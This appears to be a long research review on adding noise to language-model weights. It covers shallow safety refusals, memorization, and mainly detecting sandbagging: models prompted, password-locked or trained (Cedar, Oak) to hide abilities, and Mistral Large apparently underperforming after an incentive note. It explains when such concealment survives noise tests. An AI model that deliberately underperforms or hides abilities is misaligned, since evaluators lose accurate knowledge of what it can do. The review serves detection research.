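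$$S(\theta + \alpha \hat d_1 + \beta \hat d_2) \le S_{\text{threshold}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $S$ is usually the share of harmful requests that succeed. This defines a region in a random plane. In a space with billions of dimensions, such a plane almost certainly misses the direction of any particular fine-tuning run. Earlier research had found that random directions don't capture the path training takes, so Peng and colleagues plotted harmful fine-tuning along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones.

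### Safety training that is a few tokens deep

Some of the best-known evidence that refusals are shallow concerns positions in the response rather than places in the network. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models. They gave both harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how much the next-token probabilities differed at each position. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

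Those first tokens have a large effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers started the base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening words more likely.

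When a response already began with part of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations from the chat models rose from near zero to over 50%. Harmful fine-tuning changed the first few tokens most, and six steps of it raised the share of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

This may explain the safety basin. If a refusal depends mainly on one choice at the start, and many harmful requests lead to the same choice, noise that changes the choice for one request may change it for many others. The refusal rate would then fall suddenly and vary widely between noise draws.

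Answer length is also a poor explanation for why refusals fail early. A refusal depends on a few tokens, so noise has fewer chances to cause a mistake than it does in a page of mathematics. If refusals still fail before longer answers, the opening choice between refusing and complying may have a small margin, or noise may disturb that choice more strongly.

Later work shows that the position of a refusal depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a method that introduces training examples in stages with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor preferred responses over rejected ones. Across three models, staged training produced about three times as much total suppression of the tokens in 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method.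 The staged models also better resisted attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. But stronger suppression late in a response doesn't show that a model tolerates more weight noise, which has to be measured separately.

A model can also recognize harm long after the point where it would normally refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses and examined the model's internal activity there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart as they got longer, and the difference was much clearer at the inserted markers than at the words the model had just written.

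A model may stop refusing while still recognizing that a request is harmful. If its refusal rate falls under noise, the noise could have damaged this recognition or only its connection to refusal. Repeating the internal measurement on the damaged model would help distinguish the two.

### Memorized text and general skills

Memorized text is a plausible example of superficial learning, since reciting a passage requires no general rule. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes much of a model's recitation while leaving most of its reasoning intact. The method deletes selected parts of the weights instead of adding random noise.

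They split each weight matrix $W$ into components according to curvature. To do this, they ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text and recorded the activity $a$ entering each matrix and the slope $g$ of the loss with respect to its output. From these they calculated two averages:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are patterns in the input, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly that pattern occurs. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are patterns in the output, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much they affect the loss. Any weight matrix is a sum of components that each connect one input pattern to one output pattern:

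$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The curvature along each component is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. This approximation, called K-FAC, avoids calculating the full Hessian, which would be far too large. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They edited two kinds of matrices in three layers of OLMo-2-7B.

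| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering factual questions with a source provided | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Deleting directions that are flat on average removes memorized text, even though the loss on a memorized example usually curves sharply, because each example has its own sharp directions. Suppose a model has memorized 10,000 examples, each with a curvature of 1,000 in a direction that doesn't matter to the others. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature in each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 10 for every example keeps an average of 10, which is a hundred times higher.

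The same example suggests that memorized text would also be fragile under random noise, because the rise in loss on a memorized passage depends on the curvature for that passage, not on the average over all text. Merullo and colleagues' deletion experiment does not test this.

Merullo and colleagues also removed most of the memorized text without splitting the weights by curvature. They deleted the components with the smallest singular values, which requires no information about the loss. This left 3.0% of memorized passages from the training data intact, compared with 3.4% for the curvature method, at about the same perplexity. For famous historical quotations, the figures were 17.5% and 16.1%. In a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, the curvature method removed more of the quotations, leaving 27.7% intact, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value method.

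### Separating memorization from answer length

Recitation is a long chain of steps, because one wrong token counts as a failure. The passages from the training data were 48 tokens long. (Elsewhere the paper gives 64.) If mistakes were independent, a success rate of 3.4% would require each token to be right about 93% of the time:

$$0.034^{1/48} \approx 0.93$$

A recitation of a quotation counted as successful if the model got eight tokens right, so the 16.1% success rate corresponds to only about 80% reliability per token. Although the quotations had the higher score, they were therefore less reliable per token.

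Length doesn't explain everything, however. Merullo and colleagues also counted recitations as successful if they were at least 75% similar to the original, and by this measure the edited model still recited only 8.8% of the training passages. (Some of this could still come from an early mistake that sends the rest of the passage off course.)

Their image classifiers give a cleaner comparison because each answer is a single label, so answer length cannot explain the results. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. The network could get those labels right only by memorizing them. Deleting the low-curvature components reduced the share of these images for which the network gave the memorized wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share for which it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy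 on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The memorized labels depended more on the deleted components than the general ability to recognize objects did.

One factual test, TriviaQA, asks the same questions with and without a relevant Wikipedia page, and the required answers are equally long. Across tests of this kind, the edited model kept more of its score when the source was available. This suggests that the edit damaged recall more than the ability to answer from a passage. But the questions are also easier with the page available, so difficulty could explain the difference.

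The edit changed accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as the largest city in a country, by only a few points, but it reduced accuracy on the names of company chief executives by 78% of its original value. Merullo and colleagues ranked the facts by an estimate of how often they appear in training. A model gets more practice on common facts and probably also learns them earlier, so this result, like Munro and Cottrell's, cannot separate the effect of practice from that of age.

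In math problems, one failed step can hide abilities that survive. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added these numbers to get 220 instead of 260. The grader marks the whole answer wrong, although the model planned the solution correctly and got two of the three calculations right.

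Chained steps cannot fully explain the loss in mathematics, because the edited model also did much worse on simple problems that required adding or subtracting two-digit numbers. Low starting accuracy doesn't explain it either. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science started at a similar 26.1% and ended at 26.3%. With ten options per question, guessing scores about 10%, so the model lost more than half of its above-chance score in mathematics and none in computer science.

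Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized arithmetic problems, or it may calculate with specialized directions that few other tasks use. In the second case, arithmetic would be shallow because it would depend on a small part of the network, even if the model had learned a general method. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires the model to have learned arithmetic late.

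### Difficult items fail first

Some items fail earlier than others even within a single task, as Yang and colleagues showed by comparing a model with stroke patients. They applied multiplicative noise to one layer at a time of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model, and collected about 37 million attempts at naming 175 pictures from a clinical test. They compared its responses with those of 88 people with aphasia, a loss of language ability.

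They sorted the responses into eight categories. For each category, they tested whether the pictures that most often produced that response in patients also did so in the model:

| Response | Rank correlation between model and patients |
|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Word similar in both meaning and sound | 0.41 |
| Made-up word that sounds like the right one | 0.35 |
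| Word similar in meaning ("dog" for "cat") | 0.32 |
| Word similar only in sound ("mat" for "cat") | 0.11 |
| Made-up word unlike the right one | 0.08 |

The last two correlations were not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues had predicted both results because LLaVA produces fragments of written words and has no system for assembling speech sounds. Errors of meaning were less common than errors of sound (2.7% and 6.3%) but matched the patients better, so rarity does not explain the difference. For correct names, the match was closest when the noise was in layer 22 of 40. Other responses matched best with noise in other layers, such as layer 15 for unrelated words and layer 35 for errors of meaning.

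The model's results matched the patients' more closely in which pictures were difficult than in the kinds of errors made. Apart from non-responses, the patients' most common error on a picture never matched the model's. Even for correct names, the correlation was 0.50, so the two sets of results share only about a quarter of their variation.

Still, some of the hardest pictures for patients, such as a stethoscope and a microscope, were also hard for the model. Brains and language models learn in very different ways, so this overlap suggests that something about the items themselves matters. Difficulty is the simplest explanation, but it is related to learning history. "Stethoscope" is a rare word that people usually learn late, so its early failure could reflect difficulty, lack of practice or late learning.

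Without noise, the correlation for correct names was only 0.13. Yang and colleagues take the increase under noise as evidence that the damage itself makes the model resemble the patients, but some of the increase may come from the measurement. An undamaged model probably names each picture either correctly or incorrectly every time, which doesn't show how close it came to the other result. Averaging over 50 noise draws gives each picture a failure rate, which partly reflects how close the model was to making a mistake.

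The types of error also followed a regular order. The model's probabilities were concentrated on a few words when it gave a correct name, somewhat more spread out when it confused related words, and nearly uniform when it produced made-up words unlike the right one. So the model can lose the distinction between a cat and a dog while still recognizing an animal, much as people with semantic dementia can. This order could appear even if the model didn't learn the finer distinction later, because "dog" is a closer alternative to "cat" than an unrelated word is, and less noise can reverse a close choice.

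## Noise that restores hidden abilities

Adding noise to the weights of a sandbagging model, one that performs below its ability, can improve its answers. The noise can damage both the model's ability to do the task and whatever conceals that ability. If the concealment breaks at a lower noise scale than the ability, the score should rise when the concealment fails and fall later, when the ability fails too. A model that is already doing its best conceals nothing, so its score should hold steady and then fall.

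In the 2024 workshop paper *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues suggested that deliberate underperformance may add complexity to what a model does, which would make it less stable under noise. This was an early reason to expect noise to disrupt the concealment before the abilities it hides.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a model can in principle imitate a weaker one exactly, as long as it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the weaker one can. No test based only on answers could then distinguish the two, however many questions it included. A noise test might, because adding noise to the weights produces a different model, which may no longer be able to imitate the weaker one exactly.

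### Three reasons for underperforming

Tice and colleagues later published a full study, first posted in 2024 and since revised. Its basic procedure is the sweep described earlier, from σ = 0 to 0.01 with five noise draws. They applied noise to models that underperformed for three different reasons.

In the simplest setting, Tice and colleagues prompted each model to underperform and added noise to all its weights. Accuracy rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark they tested.

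They also tested two password-locked models, fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. This time they added the noise through low-rank adapters. Without the password, the models' scores rose much as they had for instructed models, and over a similar range of noise. With the password, the models already performed at full ability and noise didn't appreciably raise their scores, so it wasn't simply making these models better at the test.

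The third setting came closest to sandbagging that nobody had asked for. The prompt told Mistral Large to do its best, but a developer's note it came across gave it an incentive to underperform. Without noise, it solved 66.6% of 30 GSM8K math problems. In two runs with noise, it solved all 30, and these high-scoring models answered directly without mentioning the incentive. Performance also returned to normal when Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase from the prompt saying that the model's answers were being monitored. They did not establish why the model underperformed.

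The two perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. If noise had only shuffled which problems the model solved, each run would have had about a 1 in 190,000 chance of a perfect score:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{30} \approx 0.000005$$

Even in 500 such runs, the chance of at least one perfect score would have been only about 0.3%. But this result comes from one model and 30 problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the 17 comparisons with instructed models.

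### The improvement ratio

Tice and colleagues summarize each sweep with the improvement ratio:

$$\xi = \frac{\max_{\sigma} S(\sigma)}{S(0)}$$

An ordinary model should have a ratio close to 1, because very small noise leaves its score unchanged and larger noise lowers it. Mistral Large had a ratio of 1.515. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports typical ratios of about 2 for models prompted to sandbag and a much weaker effect in models trained to sandbag.

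The ratio can never exceed $1/S(0)$, where $S(0)$ is the starting score, so its maximum is 1.25 for a model that starts at 80% and 4 for one that starts at 25%. Mistral Large's 1.515 is the highest ratio its starting score allowed, but a model that went from 25% to 50% would have a higher ratio, 2, and might still be hiding much of its ability.

Choosing the best run also inflates the ratio, especially on short tests. Suppose an honest model has a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, independently in every run. On a 30-problem test, the best of 500 runs would typically solve 27 problems, for a ratio of 1.35. On a 350-problem test, the ratio would be about 1.11. (Real runs are less independent than this, because copies with little noise give nearly the same answers, so the inflation should be smaller.)

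Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell sandbagging models from ordinary ones, and it was right 96.2% of the time on cases it had not seen in training. The reliability of a positive result depends on how common sandbagging is. If the classifier errs equally often on both kinds of model and one model in 100 is sandbagging, only about 20% of the models it flags would be sandbagging.

### Newer models and scores below chance

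The effect is less consistent in newer models. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used noise as a baseline for their own method. They prompted four models to answer incorrectly on MMLU, on WMDP (questions about hazardous knowledge) and on ARC (science questions). The table shows accuracy before and after they added noise:

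| Model | MMLU | WMDP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% → 56.5% | 30.3% → 49.0% | 17.8% → 74.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% → 40.7% | 14.5% → 24.7% | 6.5% → 30.3% |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% → 33.0% | 24.8% → 33.1% | 16.5% → 45.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 45.9% | 48.8% → 42.4% | 47.5% → 53.3% |

These figures are averages of five runs, and the researchers tuned the method on separate questions, so the gains don't come from picking a lucky run. Qwen3-32B improved greatly on all three tests. GPT-OSS-20B got slightly worse on two of them, so a noise test would have missed that it was hiding some ability. Fine-tuning it on four correct demonstrations revealed this by raising its MMLU score to 62.4%.

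Some of the starting scores are well below the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option test. Unless the grader could not read its responses, a model that scores this low must recognize many of the right answers and avoid them. The low score is already evidence of sandbagging, but it makes the improvement ratio hard to interpret. If noise made a model that scores 6.5% guess at random, the ratio would be 3.8 even though the noisy model showed no knowledge.

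Llama's average on ARC ended only about 5 points above chance, but some noise draws restored a lot of the ability and others restored very little. The five noisy copies' scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is possible only if at least one copy scored above 50%. If every copy had guessed randomly, the scores would have clustered around 25%.

### Concealment in the prompt and in the weights

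A model instructed to sandbag uses the same weights as when it does its best, and only the prompt differs. If noise breaks the concealment, we learn little about what training put in the weights, because nobody trained the model to sandbag on that test. Training gave it a general ability to follow instructions, and the noise has disrupted either how the model processes this instruction or how it acts on it.

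An instruction to underperform may be unusually easily disrupted by noise because it competes with the model's strong tendency to answer correctly. Instruction following in general is probably not the problem, since it held up better under noise than mathematics did in Badkur and Dak's experiment.

A small replication shows more clearly what breaks. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes a student project from ARENA 5.0, a training program in AI safety. The author gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 350 GSM8K problems, once with a normal prompt and once with a prompt telling it to be much less capable than usual. The author scaled each of ten noise draws to five different sizes, so each curve follows a single direction through weight space, unlike the curves from Tice and colleagues, who took a fresh draw at each noise scale.

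Only some draws of noise raised the sandbagging model's score. The model most often underperformed by skipping the step-by-step reasoning and guessing. Across the noisy copies, accuracy was closely related to how often the model skipped its reasoning. With the normal prompt, it rarely skipped its reasoning at any noise level.

In this model, noise may have restored the ability mostly by changing how the answer began, since the model usually solves the problem once it starts to reason. As with refusals, much may depend on the first few tokens, where the choice may be close enough for a little noise to reverse it. The author also found that small changes in the wording of the prompt had large effects on whether the model sandbagged at all, which suggests that the choice is close.

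When a model is almost equally likely to reason through a question or guess, noise can make either more likely. With some random draws of noise, a small amount lowered the sandbagging model's score and a larger amount of the same noise raised it. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the model skipped its reasoning, so the smaller amount probably made it guess more often.

Some of the underperformance took other forms. In one problem, a monster eats a ship every hundred years for three centuries, but the sandbagging model calculated as though it ate one every year. This error could have been deliberate or an ordinary mistake. Noise that makes the model reason again might not remove such errors.

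Niyigaba and colleagues provide more direct evidence that instructed concealment can be shallow. They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and grouped the heads by how closely their activity varied together across 400 questions. Then they switched off the heads that lost the most connections within their group when the prompt called for sandbagging. They did this only at the last token of the prompt.

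| MMLU accuracy when prompted to sandbag | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Random heads switched off | 22.4% | 27.1% |
| Selected heads switched off | 53.0% | 64.8% |
| Noise on all the weights | 33.0% | 56.5% |

Switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect, so the result depends on which heads the researchers chose. This comparison supports the claim that the concealment is shallow. The noise result alone does not, because noise affects every head at once and can't show how many heads the concealment depends on.

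Fine-tuning puts the concealment in a password-locked model's weights, so a noise test can reveal something about what training did. But the evidence from these models conflicts. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two password-locked Mistral models, which scored about 16% with noise. The models scored 58% and 51% with five worked examples in the prompt, so they had much more ability than the noise brought out.

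### A model in which the weakest part breaks first

Mahran turns the basic prediction into a formal model. A language model's reply to an input $s$ is the result of two steps:

$$\text{reply} = E(P(s))$$

The perception step $P$ determines which inputs the model can tell apart, and the emission step $E$ turns what it perceives into a reply. Concealing an ability requires a trigger that the model can perceive, such as an instruction or a missing password, and a link, the part of $E$ that connects the trigger to a worse answer. The concealment fails if noise destroys either one.

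The central assumption is that the weakest part breaks first as a single noise draw is scaled up. Each distinction the model detects, and each part of the emission step, is assumed to work until the noise reaches a certain scale and to fail at every larger scale. Parts that the input and weights carry more strongly break later, and parts that need more layers of processing break earlier. It is also assumed that once the trigger or the link is gone, the model replies as it would under the same noise without any concealment.

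Mahran derives from this a proposition that noise first exposes the hidden skill and then degrades it. Let $\sigma_e$ be the noise scale at which the trigger or the link breaks, whichever comes first, and suppose it is the same for every question. Below $\sigma_e$, the model still conceals the skill, and its replies stay the same until some other part they depend on breaks. From $\sigma_e$ on, the model replies as it would without the concealment, and its replies get worse as the noise destroys more of the skill.

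The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Mahran also assumes that concealment depends on a small share of the input or the weights, while the task depends on most of them. The model therefore explains why performance could rise, but it isn't independent evidence that concealment is shallow.

The model is also an idealization, as Mahran acknowledges. Real noise degrades parts gradually, and its effect varies between draws. The student project also found an effect that the model leaves out. Small noise may have made Qwen guess more often, which would have temporarily strengthened the concealment. In Mahran's model, a score can drop before $\sigma_e$ only because the noise has broken part of the skill, and the answers that part supported stay lost at higher noise.

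### A worked example

Suppose a model can solve 90 of 100 problems but solves only 30 when sandbagging. The 90 problems fall into three groups of 30, and each group depends on a part of the skill that fails at a different noise level. While sandbagging, the model solves 10 problems from each group. The sandbagging stops working at σ = 0.004.

For problem $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the model can solve it, let $c_i$ be 1 if the model still solves it while sandbagging, and let $b_i$ be the noise scale at which the skill for it breaks. The number of problems solved is

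$$S(\sigma) = \begin{cases} \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[\sigma < b_i] & \text{if } \sigma < \sigma_e \\ \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{1}[\sigma < b_i] & \text{if } \sigma \ge \sigma_e \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\sigma < b_i]$ is 1 while the skill for problem $i$ still works and 0 afterwards. The first three rows of the table show the same concealment with less and less robust skills. The last row shows an honest model that can solve only 30 problems, 10 in each group.

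| Skill breaks at | σ = 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Ratio ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006, 0.008, 0.010 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest model: 0.006, 0.008, 0.010 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

With the most robust skill, the score triples when the concealment breaks. Two-thirds of the least robust skill is gone by that point, so the score only returns to where it started. In that case the improvement ratio is 1, the same as for the honest model, even though the sandbagging model is hiding its ability to solve 60 more problems.

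The concealment is equally fragile in all three sandbagging rows, so the size of the rise reflects how much of the skill is left when the concealment breaks, not how fragile the concealment is. The absence of a rise therefore doesn't show that a model is honest.

If the model is right, the rise should be smaller on tasks that need more layers of processing, because the skills they require break earlier. It should also be smaller on tasks with many chained steps. Tice and colleagues similarly warn that a harder benchmark may involve more fragile behaviors and show a weaker effect.

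Mahran also predicts that once the concealment breaks, a model should give the same answers with the instruction to underperform as without it, under the same noise. In the first row of the table, it would solve the same 60 problems at σ = 0.006 in both cases. If noise had raised the score in some other way, such as by turning some wrong answers right and some right ones wrong, the totals could match while the answers differed. A researcher could check this by giving the same noisy copies each question with and without the instruction and comparing the answers one by one.

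### Honest models can also improve

The prediction also requires that noise doesn't help honest models much, but Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that it often does. They added random noise to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and measured what share of 500 noisy copies did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 64% for the model with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

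Gan and Isola used this to improve models without ordinary training. They made thousands of noisy copies, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of training questions, and combined their answers to each test question by voting. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 86.7%. Their breakdown of the gains implies that the original model scored about 56% under the same strict grading, so accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 1.5, about the same as for Mistral Large. The test questions were different from the ones used to choose the copies, so luck in choosing them can't explain the gain. Voting accounts for part of it, since a single noisy copy was much less effective than 50.

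More than half of this gain came from formatting, and a formatting gain could easily be mistaken for a recovered hidden ability. On 19.0% of the test questions, the original model had found the right number but written it in a form that the grader rejected. On another 12.3%, the noisy copies corrected a wrong answer.

Gan and Isola considered whether their models might have been sandbagging. Their best evidence against this is that the method also worked on the base version of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. OLMo 3's training data and methods are public, so they could check that nobody had trained it to underperform.

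The researchers think pretraining leaves a model's weights at a compromise between many tasks. In a large model, many nearby settings of the weights are better for one task and worse for others. They ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and the rankings for different tasks agreed less in larger models.

Testing a model on many tasks could help distinguish restored abilities from chance improvements. If the model is sandbagging on all of them for the same reason, noise that disrupts the sandbagging should raise all its scores, while noise that happens to suit one task should raise that score and lower some of the others. This test wouldn't help if the model sandbags on only one subject.

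Comparing a sandbagging model with an honest version of itself is easy in the laboratory, because the researcher knows which prompt or password turns the concealment off. Someone testing a suspect model doesn't know this and has to compare it with other models believed to be honest. That comparison is weaker if large honest models also improve under noise. The 96.2% accuracy of Tice and colleagues' classifier may therefore not carry over to models that differ from the ones it was trained on.

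### Fragile concealment and recent concealment

A large rise that survives these checks shows that the concealment was more fragile than the skill on that test, under that kind of noise. The experiments don't support the claim that the concealment broke first because the model learned it last.

It hardly makes sense to ask when an instructed model learned to conceal an ability. The instruction came in the prompt, after training had ended, and the model may have learned the abilities it uses to follow it as early as the skill it hides. The 17 significant results come from this setting, so the strongest evidence for the effect doesn't show whether it depends on how recently the model learned to conceal.

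Mistral Large has the same problem. Its underperformance depended on a note and a phrase about monitoring, and deleting the phrase ended it. Training may have given the model a tendency to respond to such incentives, but the experiment doesn't show when.

The password-locked models learned concealment last, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment, noise disrupted the concealment before the skill. The order of learning may not explain this. The concealment is also a narrow rule that depends on one feature of the prompt, and it came from a short period of fine-tuning, while the skill drew on far more training. Any of these differences could make the concealment more fragile.

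Researchers could separate them by training otherwise identical models with the same lock, adding it early in some and late in others, and continuing to train the early lock so that it persists. The models would need the same total training on the lock, the same hidden skill and the same score without the password. If late locks then broke at lower noise scales than early ones, recency would be a plausible cause.

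## When concealment is trained into the weights

Noise restores much less of an ability when someone has carefully trained the model to hide it. The main evidence comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the December 2025 audit led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team built sandbagging models, and a blue team had to find them. The blue team did not use noise during the game. The researchers tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, so a real auditor would probably do worse.

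### Two models that imitate a weaker one

The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, are fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The red team trained both to behave like the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless the prompt contained a password.

Cedar underperforms on many kinds of tasks. Its password is a string of special tokens at the start of the prompt. It was trained to match the small model's probabilities for every possible next word, which imitates the small model more closely than copying the words it chose. Oak underperforms only on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string. Its password is two-space indentation in the tool descriptions. Oak performs best with that formatting, and makes mistakes with the usual four spaces, such as writing its tool calls in the wrong format.

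Cedar's wrong answers look like honest mistakes. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar went through the items, ignored the number of trombones and answered 8 instead of 11. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

### A small rise under noise

The researchers added noise to both models through low-rank adapters and calculated the improvement ratio, using the best score across all noise scales and random seeds. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well (p = 0.018). Models that had been told to sandbag, but not trained to, typically had a ratio of about 2.

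A gap this small is little help in telling whether the model sandbagged a particular task. The paper gives spreads of 0.116 and 0.076 around the two averages. If these are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others.

Cedar and Oak could not have reached an average ratio of 2 on the tasks in the table just by recovering the performance they hid. These are the tasks on which they scored at least 5 percentage points lower without the password than with it. The last column gives the ratio they would have had if noise had brought their score back to exactly what it was with the password.

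| Model and task | Without password | With password | After training on one demonstration | Ratio at full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 90% | 92% | 1.20 |
| Cedar, science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 45% | 54% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, capture-the-flag | 31% | 58% | 59% | 1.87 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 1.63 |
| Oak, capture-the-flag | 28% | 41% | 64% | 1.46 |

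Full recovery would have given an average ratio of about 1.48, so 1.094 is roughly a fifth of the way there. But the ratios varied a lot. Cedar's reached 1.25 on both the reasoning puzzles and the science questions, so the best noisy copies did about as well as Cedar did with the password. Some of that was probably luck, but it would be wrong to conclude that noise never got past Cedar's concealment.

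Noise also raised many scores when the password was present and the models weren't sandbagging, though often by slightly less. With and without the password, the ratio was higher the further a model had fallen below the original Llama model (the correlation was 0.74). The researchers concluded that noise detects underperformance whatever its cause. For example, the red team hadn't trained Oak to sandbag on the reasoning puzzles, but it scored 80% on them with or without its password, compared with 88% for the original model. Noise raised Oak's score on these puzzles too.

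The correlation is probably somewhat inflated. A low starting score increases both the shortfall and the ratio, so if the starting score was measured too low by chance, both would look larger than they are. The researchers ran the noise test only on Cedar and Oak, not on the game's three honest models, so the experiment doesn't show how often the test would wrongly suggest sandbagging in a model that had never learned it.

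### One correct demonstration

Fine-tuning on a single example worked far better. For each task, the researchers picked a question that the model kept getting wrong and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, kept getting right. They then trained the model on Claude's answer for up to 64 passes and kept the checkpoint with the best score on the task. As the table shows, this raised the score on every sandbagged task to at least the password score.

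Removing the concealment accounts for only part of that gain. Oak rose from 28% to 64% on capture-the-flag, well past the 41% it scored with its password. The same kind of training raised the original Llama model from 57% to 63%.

This concealment withstood most random noise, which might suggest that the models had learned it deeply, but it broke down within 64 steps of training on one example, which suggests the opposite.

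How easily training removed the concealment also depended on the training data. When the researchers trained Cedar on one science question, its score rose by 17 points on capture-the-flag and by 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on a reasoning puzzle did not raise its capture-the-flag score. The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, using about 4,000 examples over roughly 1,000 steps, and neither sandbagger improved. However, this training damaged performance on most tasks, which could have hidden a partial recovery.

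Training on a demonstration can also produce false positives. It raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not sandbagging, from 61% to 71% on the reasoning puzzles. The researchers therefore recommend the training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without having been deliberately trained to.

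### Why training worked where noise did not

One reason is simply that training is directed and noise is random. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, give a more specific explanation. They argue that fine-tuning mostly switches on abilities that a model already has, and that a very simple change is enough to do it. Their shift adapter leaves all the weights alone and adds one learned vector $b_\ell$ to the model's internal activity $h_\ell$ after each layer $\ell$:

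$$h_\ell(x) \leftarrow h_\ell(x) + b_\ell$$

The vector is the same for every input $x$, so it contains no information about any particular question. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, shift adapters raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as ordinary low-rank adapters (74.5%). The knowledge needed to tell one answer from another must therefore already have been in the model.

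This fits what happened to Cedar. One worked example is far too little to teach a model science or programming, but it may be enough to find a change that stops the model from imitating a weaker one.

Random noise can also produce a push of this kind, but almost always in the wrong direction. Gröger and colleagues studied nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or persona. A learned shift typically kept at least half of its effect when they rotated it by up to 50 degrees, or scaled it to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its original length. They also tested low-rank adapters with random weights, which closely resemble the noise in the audit. These moved different inputs in largely the same direction, but that direction was about 86 degrees from the learned shift, nearly a right angle. The angle is only a rough guide, because trained low-rank adapters worked well at an average of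 about 58 degrees from the shift.

If this explanation is right, random noise should succeed more often when a wider range of shifts produces the behavior. To test this, the researchers made 300 noisy copies of each model and looked for copies that got better at each behavior. They divided the model-behavior pairs into four groups by the width of that range. They found no improved copies in the narrowest group, but found some for 17% of the pairs in the widest.

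None of these models was sandbagging, so applying the result to Cedar and Oak is an inference. The result suggests that the outcome of a noise test may depend on how many weight changes would turn the concealment off. If only a narrow range of changes can do so, the concealment would look robust under noise, even if a few steps of training would turn it off.

The form of the concealment may matter too. The small Qwen model in the student project underperformed mostly by guessing instead of reasoning, a single choice that a little noise could reverse. Cedar learned to imitate a weaker model at every word, so its underperformance may not depend on any one choice.

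### Activation noise and a locked mathematics model

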